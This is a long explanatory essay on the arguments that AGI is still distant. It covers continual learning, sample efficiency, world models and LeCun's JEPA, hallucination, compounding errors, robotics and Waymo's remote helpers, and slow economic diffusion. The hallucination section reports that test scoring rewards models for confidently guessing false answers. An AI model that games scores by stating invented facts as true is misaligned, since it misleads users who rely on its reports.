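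Developers mostly have their models write notes instead. Patel doubts that notes are enough. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until the first mistake, then sending the student away and writing instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions. A new bookkeeper likewise learns many things that no colleague would think to write down, such as which clients' excuses to believe.

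Notes still help models more than this comparison suggests. GPT-6 Astra did far better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning between moves, so a model can learn a lot in working memory alone. But a game is short, and everything that matters is on the screen. Two weeks after Astra's release, Musser still listed limits on learning among the shortcomings of current models.

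Karpathy's view of agents changed within months. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically started to work the previous December. According to 杨's *卡帕西辟谣* (2026), he joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May, planning to build a group that uses the company's model Claude to speed up pretraining research. 财新网's *超级科技网红卡帕希* (2026) presents the move as an attempt to be at the forefront of AI agents. None of this amounts to a retraction of his ten-year estimate, which also covered continual learning, but one part of his complaint, that agents could not do the work, was soon outdated.

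Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), sees a more fundamental problem. He argued on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal in the world to check its output against. He wants a system that keeps learning from its own experience for as long as it runs. As Patel restates the case, animals make sense of the world from experience, without labeled examples, so machines shouldn't need anything more.

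Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth because evolution built in the ability. He calls pretraining on the internet a "crappy evolution", the practical way to give a machine a comparable start. Patel objected that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks pretraining supplies both knowledge and a way of learning. He suspects that the knowledge hinders agents, since they do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove most of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

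Sutton's objection is somewhat weaker now that developers have added reinforcement learning to language models. A model that earns a reward for each correct answer does have a goal and learn from consequences. But it stops learning this way when training ends, whatever its size, so the critics are right that scale alone will not produce continual learning. It is still unclear whether that requires a new kind of machine or could come from better note-keeping and cheap, frequent retraining, and the answer greatly affects how soon general AI could arrive.

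### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever did as much as anyone to get the industry to rely on scaling. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist while it built the first GPT models, and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In December 2024 he told a research conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

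Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he said that today's models are an even more extreme version of the first. This would explain why a model can win programming contests but introduce a new bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the original when asked to fix the new one.

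A 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while Llama 3's training text is more than 100,000 times as long. One explanation is that people need less data because they inherit abilities that evolution developed, as Karpathy's zebra suggests. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people also have a better method of learning than models do.

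LeCun, the former Meta scientist, compares children and language models by bytes of data rather than words. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of some 115 trillion bytes. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 60 trillion bytes at about four bytes each. By this count the child has received more data than the model, though of another kind. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. The calculation shows that words are a poor unit for comparing a child with a machine, but not that the two learn equally well from the same material.

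Poor sample efficiency matters most where data are scarce and developers can't generate more, as with patients who have a rare disease or thirty years of experience in running a particular port. It matters less in mathematics, where developers can generate endless problems. Even a model that needs 100,000 times as much reading as a child may still be a bargain, because a developer pays for training once and can then run millions of copies. A trained model can also learn quickly within a task, as Astra did in its games.

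Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to twenty years. After the interview he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His view is more moderate than the headlines about the end of scaling suggested. It also fits 2026 fairly well, since models improved greatly that year but were still trained on vastly more text than any person could read.

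### A model of the physical world

LeCun's objection concerns both what models learn from and how much. In February 2025 he told the news agency AFP that larger language models alone would not bring AI to the human level (Fortune, 2025). His position had not softened by July 2026, when he explained at the RAISE conference why he had left Meta and why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

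He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that lets it work out the consequences of an action before taking it. The Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries small models of outside reality and of its own possible actions. Anyone who has moved a glass back from the edge of a table has used such a model. A chatbot can explain the potential energy of a falling glass, but it learned this from descriptions. Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who warned against treating narrow successes as steps to general intelligence, complains in the same article that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. Nobody has established what such a model must include, or that having one would bring general intelligence.

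In a 2024 study that tests this objection, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to produce valid routes almost every time. When they closed 1% of the streets to force detours, its accuracy fell to 67%. The map implied by its routes included streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others. The model had learned which turns usually follow which, and its accuracy on ordinary routes had made this look like knowledge of the city.

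Other experiments show that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the world behind them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Even in the taxi study, a model trained on random journeys formed a better map than those trained on sensible ones, presumably because random journeys cover more of the city. But training does not guarantee that the model will be complete. The leading systems now learn from images too, though their failures at counting regions in a drawing suggest that LeCun still has a point about sight.

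### LeCun's alternative and AMI Labs

LeCun's proposed solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). If a camera films a car approaching a junction lined with trees, a system that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to predict every leaf, which is impossible and useless. A JEPA predicts only a compact description of the scene, which can include the car's position and speed and leave out the leaves.

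The system has an encoder, which turns a frame into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor. During training the encoder processes an earlier frame and a later one. The predictor receives the first representation, together with any action taken in between, and tries to produce the second. Training then reduces

error = distance between predictor(encoder(earlier frame), action) and encoder(later frame)

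To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through the predictor, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, carries out the first action, and then plans again.

Training can fail if the encoder gives every frame the same representation, because the predictor is then always right even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a second term to the error that penalises representations for being too similar. Balancing such terms is hard, and French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes the systems as notoriously fragile in practice.

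LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It plans to apply its technology in areas including industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare, according to a company statement quoted by Conffab.

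The most concrete result so far is LeWorldModel, by LeCun, Lucas Maes and collaborators at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila. It learns directly from pixels and trains with only two terms, one for prediction and one to prevent collapse. It has about 15 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. This is useful progress on the fragility problem, but it concerns small control tasks and gives little indication of whether the method can produce the broad competence that language models already have.

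Later work from LeCun's circle was more mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from late May 2026 gave a mathematical proof supporting the aim of JEPA training, but also showed that current models remain brittle. In July, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*, an AMI speaker told the ICML machine-learning conference that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over world models that generate images. In a September panel discussion summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products.

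LeCun claims that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that JEPA might. Failures of language models are not evidence for the second claim. AMI has attracted money and published promising research, but it has not shown a system that does something economically or scientifically important that language models cannot. A year is a short time for a new method, though, and neural networks spent decades out of favour.

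### Facts that the model makes up

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of pure scaling, is mainly concerned with reliability. Language models hallucinate, stating false things as fluently as true ones. In a May 2025 essay, he gave the example of a chatbot that called the actor Harry Shearer British, although any encyclopedia lists his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus argues that the model keeps no separate record for each person and instead blends what it has learned about many similar people. Shearer is a comic actor who appeared in a famous film about an English rock band, so the model labeled him British. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules like those in a database or logic program.

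Many researchers shared Marcus's worry in early 2025. In the survey for AAAI (2025), a panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 60% of those who answered the relevant questions disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. The report notes that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its questions are deliberately hard, and most people would do far worse without looking anything up. A better test of Marcus's complaint is how a model responds when it lacks the answer.

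Researchers at OpenAI offered a different explanation in September 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none, so developers who train for high scores train models to guess. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its answer was more than 75% likely to be right.

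OpenAI reported that on the SimpleQA test, its older o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22%, but it declined about half of the questions and got only 26% wrong. The older model would rank higher if only correct answers counted. The result undermines the idea that the design of language models makes invented answers unavoidable, although an error rate of 26% is still far too high for a reference book.

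Developers have also given models search engines, calculators and programs that check their work. AAAI describes a method that compares a model's output with a set of explicit rules and discards whatever breaks them. Both this method and a language model that writes mathematics for the proof checker Lean are close to what Marcus recommends. Marcus made clear in his reply to Jensen Huang in September 2026 that he has not changed his mind about AGI, and he can fairly claim that explicit, rule-based tools turned out to be important. But developers added these tools to language models within a few years, without abandoning the models, so the tools' importance is weak support for the view that AGI is distant.

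### Do errors compound?

LeCun has presented a more general argument against reliability in talks since 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it. If every step has a chance e of going wrong, and no error can be undone, then an answer of n steps is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, or one mistake in a hundred steps, the chance of a correct answer is 37% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. A larger model might have a lower e, but for any fixed e above zero, the chance still approaches zero as the task gets longer. On this argument, models that write long answers are bound to fail.

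The arithmetic is right, but it wrongly assumes that no error can be undone. If the model or another program repairs 95% of the model's mistakes before they do any damage, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of completing 500 steps correctly rises from 0.7% to about 78%. A second check that independently catches 95% of the remaining mistakes would raise that chance to almost 99%.

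| Steps in the task | No repair | 95% of errors repaired | A second, independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% | 98.8% |
| 2,000 | Practically zero | 37% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% | 78% |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample. If each of its 17 million lines had carried just a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the odds against a flawless proof would have been about 24 million to one. The proof succeeded because Lean rejected faulty lines and the model could try again. The formula also counts any departure from one correct sequence as a failure, but there are usually many good ways to phrase a sentence or write a program.

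LeCun's argument still applies to the errors that are not repaired. In the table, repairing 95% of errors gives a system the same chance of success on a task twenty times as long, but that chance still falls as tasks get longer. For a 99% chance of completing 500 steps, the system would have to repair about 99.8% of its errors. That is feasible for software with good tests but much harder for a month of unsupervised office work, where a misunderstanding on the first day may produce no visible error until a client complains.

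Two further conditions often fail outside mathematics. The second check in the table helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a model misreads a contract and then asks a copy of itself to check the result, the copy may well misread it the same way, and the chance of success at 500 steps stays near 78%. Errors also have to be caught while they can still be repaired. A model can rewrite a faulty paragraph, but it cannot unsend a payment or restore a database that has no backup. Long unsupervised work therefore depends on how good the checks are and how many actions can be reversed, and neither necessarily improves when the model gets larger.

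### What the AAAI survey asked

People who think today's methods will fall short often cite the March 2025 AAAI report as evidence that most experts agree with them. A panel of 24 researchers, led by the association's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote the report and surveyed the association's community. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

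AAAI reported that 76% of respondents to its survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer, and according to AAAI only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI (machines with bodies). The 76% may therefore be a share of a much smaller group than the 475 researchers newspapers usually cite, and one with a particular interest in AGI. The report's chapter on embodied AI includes a warning about this kind of self-selection in its own results.

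Even if the 76% were perfectly representative, it would not predict when AGI will arrive, because respondents were asked whether one route leads to AGI, not how long another might take. A respondent who expected a breakthrough in continual learning in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely" without contradiction. Karpathy, Sutskever and Patel all think that something important is missing, but none of them puts it generations away. Karpathy said about a decade, Sutskever said five to twenty years, and Patel guessed in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by about 2032.

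The phrase "current AI approaches" is also ambiguous. In 2020 scaling meant training a larger network on more text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the panel, seems to have had that meaning in mind when he criticised the "vast investments in scaling" to *New Scientist*, in remarks quoted by TechSpot. By the time of the survey, OpenAI had released models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The AAAI report also discusses "large reasoning models", retrieval of documents and fact-checking tools as existing techniques. Respondents could have counted these as current approaches or as departures from them.

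A model in December 2026 may have learned from text, images and millions of graded attempts at problems. It may also keep notes, search the web, run programs and send its work to a proof checker. Musser notes that language models can now call on other computational modules to cover their weak spots. The survey gives no way to decide between two views of such a system. Someone who answered "unlikely" in 2025 could say that scaling failed and developers had to add other things, while someone who answered "likely" could say that developers scaled up language models and it worked.

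## Why do robots and self-driving cars trail chatbots?

Developers have added search engines, calculators and proof checkers to language models, but these software tools don't help a machine pick up a cup. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could barely match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have had to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made us good enough at these skills to use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and it seems hard to us partly because we have not evolved to do it well.

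Evolution can't be the whole explanation, because machines have since learned some of the skills that evolved long ago. Software can now pick out a face in a crowd, which was far beyond the computers of 1988. It learned to once developers had millions of labelled photographs to train it on. Robot hands have improved much less, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks this is largely because nobody has a comparable collection of touch data.

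### Learning to use a hand

Brooks points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that neural networks learned speech, images and text with help from older technology. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a distant listener needs. Cameras and writing likewise preserve what someone elsewhere needs to see or read, but no technology stores a touch and replays it to someone else.

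The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see and had feeling in the rest of her hand. Tesla and Figure, two companies that build humanoid robots, said in 2025 that they would train their machines largely on video of people doing chores, but video does not record how hard the fingers press.

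A reader of the essay objected that sceptics used to make the same argument about language. They said that a machine trained only on words could not use them well, because words refer to things. Brooks concedes that language models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding" in experience, and that this surprised him. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people and could not do most factory work, where workers often have to find and identify parts they cannot see. His argument against relying on video alone is convincing, but it is a weaker reason to expect decades of delay, because engineers can build touch sensors. He praises a group at MIT that records touch data from a robot hand while a person's gloved hand guides it.

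Collecting training data with real robots is slow. OpenAI's Dota program practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years because a computer can run many copies of a game at high speed. A thousand real robots working day and night would need 45 years to match that, and they would break things and wear out. Simulated robots can practise faster, and many walking robots learn this way, but simulators are much worse at reproducing how a shirt crumples or a wet glass slips than at reproducing walking.

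Robots also have to be safe near people. Most two-legged robots stay upright by using powerful motors to correct each wobble, and if one falls anyway, its metal legs may swing fast enough to injure someone. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so its fall releases about sixteen times as much energy. A small robot that seems safe at a trade fair is therefore poor evidence that a full-sized one will be safe. The red button that stops a factory robot by cutting its power may make a walking robot fall over. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from full-sized walking robots, and a robot can't help someone out of bed from that distance.

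### Predictions with dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the list, "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, and "BY 2040" means by 2040. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, when he would be 95. The table lists some of his predictions about robots and AI, with their status in Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

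| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Suction grippers are much better, but jointed hands have improved very slowly |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration of a home robot that copes with clutter and even one step |
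| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No demonstration, and perhaps none this decade |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids obvious patterns | Laboratory demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Half achieved; "I was too optimistic" |
| An AI has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
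| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands humans as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

Brooks says his predictions "held up pretty well", though he was slightly too optimistic overall. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so he could be too optimistic and still be right. Choosing very late dates would have guaranteed a perfect record so far, but Brooks deserves credit because he was contradicting people who gave much earlier dates. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen should have come true by the end of 2025, and he says none has.

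He also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. Language models became that thing in 2023, and the crucial paper on their design had come out in June 2017. But he did not foresee that it would be language models, and he says he was lucky with the date. Even in January 2023, he thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, which Gary Marcus favours. He was predicting how fast research, publicity and deployment move, not what anyone would invent, so his record gives him more authority on robots than on chatbots.

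Brooks is arguably too harsh on conversational agents. He says that language models have no memory they can update beyond the text they are processing, but ChatGPT has kept notes about its users between conversations since 2024. It does not continuously update its weights, though, and Brooks thinks a conversational agent would probably need to.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks was already confident by mid-2026 that no doorstep delivery robot would be in use before 2028. He said the same of robots that help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed, because nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks. Companies show humanoids working in homes, but he compares those homes to film sets, with wide clear paths and nobody else around.

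### From a Munich motorway to 4,000 taxis

Driverless cars are the best test of Brooks's scepticism because they move among people and have reached the market, though only after decades of work. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself along a motorway for about 20 kilometres at about 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after the Munich team's demonstration.

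Most of the years spent developing self-driving cars went into handling situations that seldom arise. Engineers can film thousands of hours of easy motorway driving on clear days, but a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light is rare, and each case differs from the last. Brooks describes watching an empty Waymo outside his San Francisco house in November 2025 as it tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out of the back. The car could have pushed the load into the truck's driver, so Brooks blocked its way on foot each time. He says a human driver would have seen what was happening and turned around.

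Safety is also hard to prove because deaths are rare. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet with a rate of exactly one would still have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would only just give the usual 95% confidence that the fleet was safer. The company would also have changed its software many times along the way. Waymo's total passed 300 million miles in October 2026, according to an announcement by Alphabet's chief executive reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026). Minor collisions are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact at all, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A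 Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts the rate at 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 to 4,000 in October. The company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target was 8,000 by the end of 2026, which gave it about ten weeks to double its fleet (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). But Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents, and began to return to them only at the end of July. On 4 July, its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in the north of San Francisco, where crowds had gathered for fireworks.

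Waymo has not shown that it can make money either. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Those figures also cover the division's other businesses. But Hubbard notes that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter were without a passenger, and a car earns nothing on those miles.

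Some of this growth has been faster than Brooks expected. He thought that Waymo would double from five major US cities to ten in 2026, but by late October Hong counted 15, with another 15 listed as next. Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service would reach 50 cities before 2028, and all 30 would still fall short of that.

Another of Brooks's predictions has held up less well. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He has not marked the prediction wrong, because people help the cars remotely and Waymo often chooses the stopping place itself. But in 2026 he decided to count services with remote helpers when assessing his 50-city prediction. If he did the same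 here, his only remaining objection would be that passengers can't always choose where the car stops.

### The people behind the cars

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. It cut electricity to up to 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025) and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped in the road and blocked junctions.

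Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and later began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less. Brooks compares the requests to a debugging feature that engineers would normally make unnecessary before a large launch.

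The cars need little help in ordinary conditions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, when the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, even if every agent was busy all day. Companies can staff a service this thinly only if cars need help at different times. Suppose a power cut makes 1,000 cars ask for help at once, and each request takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all, and by then many of the first cars would be waiting at another dark junction. A thousand taxi drivers would not have to wait for help, because each could use their own judgement. An earthquake could be worse than a power cut, since it might also disable the phone network or keep the agents at home.

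Waymo's remote assistance agents answer questions and give advice, which the car may reject, and Waymo says that they do not drive. The company told the US Senate that some American staff could move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour but had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of the agents work in the Philippines, as emerged at a Senate hearing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After questioning seven companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the industry of a "stunning lack of transparency" about such workers. Waymo also has customer-service staff and pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

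Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, Hubbard reports from California's data, or about once every 200 miles. This suggests that Brooks was far off when he wrote in January 2026 that a remote human was believed to step in "every few miles". Cars may request help more often than they stop for it, because a car might get an answer without stopping. Still, about one ride in 25 involves such a stop, which is close to what most people mean by driverless. But the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so more driving has so far required more help.

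### Teenagers, cats and humanoids

Yann LeCun often says that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no AI understands the physical world as well as a house cat. He takes this as evidence that machines lack a world model. But the teenager has also spent 17 years watching things move, and American teenagers have roughly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, so no company could sell a robotaxi that drove like one. The cat is a better example because it will jump onto a cluttered shelf it has never seen before, whereas most robots that somersault on stage have practised the exact routine on that kind of floor.

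Humanoid robots are much further from ordinary use than self-driving taxis are. When Brooks reviewed the field in January 2026, the machines ran for only minutes on a battery and could not get up after a fall without help. Companies that planned to put them in customers' homes intended to have a person operate them remotely. One chief executive nevertheless expected humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Others in the industry were more cautious. A technology chief at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

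Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why anyone will want those robots once humanoids arrive. But he has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands that had arms but no legs. He predicts that in the decade to 2036 the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", though it may improve markedly.

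Some results suggest that robots may learn faster than Brooks expects. In April 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot with two arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. It made mistakes and could not climb a step, so it did not meet Brooks's standard for a home robot. But the company had found that training in more homes improved the robot's work in unfamiliar ones, much as more text had improved language models. If that continues, companies that sell even mediocre robots could improve them with data from every customer, as Waymo collects data from every mile its cars drive.

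### Does general AI need a body?

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so slow progress in robotics is weak evidence about when AI will meet it. Robots' limitations are evidence that AGI is distant only under a definition that includes physical work, such as the surveys' high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI also requires machines to be "unaided", so a taxi that sometimes asks a person what to do would not qualify, however little help it needs.

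Driverless cars may still be a useful precedent for office work. A program that handles 98% of an insurer's claims correctly may be as far from working alone as the minivan of 1995 was, if the other 2% include the unusual and expensive ones. The comparison is imperfect because software can often leave a difficult claim for a person to review later, while a car at a dark junction has to act immediately. An insurer could therefore automate most of its work long before the program could handle every claim, and a firm selling such a program has less reason to wait than Waymo had.

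Machines may also do much physical work without matching the human hand. Brooks expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many with wheels, suction cups or simple two-fingered grippers, and all marketed as humanoids regardless of their shape. Such machines could transform warehouses and farms but would not be enough for HLMI. HLMI covers every task, so it arrives only when machines can do the last one, which could well be something like helping a frail person out of the bath.

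## Why might AI sell quickly yet change the economy slowly?

Driverless taxis took more than three decades to reach the public, but ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months of its release. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a developer can offer a new model to every customer on the day it is ready. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University accept this but still expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

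Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a word that has misled some readers. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was when they wrote. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they remark that their view could count as sceptical only inside the "Silicon Valley bubble". They reject the narrower idea that a sufficiently capable model would transform the economy soon after it left the laboratory.

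### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often conflate. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into everyday use, which happens in two parts. People first learn to use a product, and then organisations, laws and habits change to suit it. The table follows Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which list a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

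| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of whether professionals work better with the product | Unreliable models, and the last details of engineering |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
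| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A leap in invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam in 2023, but the exam rewards knowledge that a language model can retrieve. A practising lawyer also has to decide what to argue, and good lawyers disagree about that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession.

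Progress is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. People can find a mistake like this only by comparing the tool's warnings with what happened to real patients, and that takes time however good the model is.

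For observers who expect AI to change the economy slowly, the main historical example is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David studied. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, kept the shafts and saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity.

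The comparison with electrification fits some parts of adopting AI better than others. Factory owners hesitated partly because they would have had to scrap steam equipment that still worked, while an insurer does not have to scrap equipment to use a language model. The insurer still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes, which approvals to keep and what junior staff should now learn, and those decisions resemble the slow part of electrification.

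Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that the evidence so far fitted the framework. He expects the framework to hold unless a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, breaks the pattern. That condition limits how much history can prove. People had to do all the adapting to electricity and computers, so neither case shows what happens when the new technology can do some of the adapting itself.

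### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks reached a similar view from his own career. In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blamed bad predictions on people who jump between processes that run at very different speeds:

- A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Brooks traces language models back to a mathematical model of the neuron published in 1943.
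- Hype can build within months. He saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later nearly all the AI advertisements on them were for agents.
- Deployment at scale usually takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

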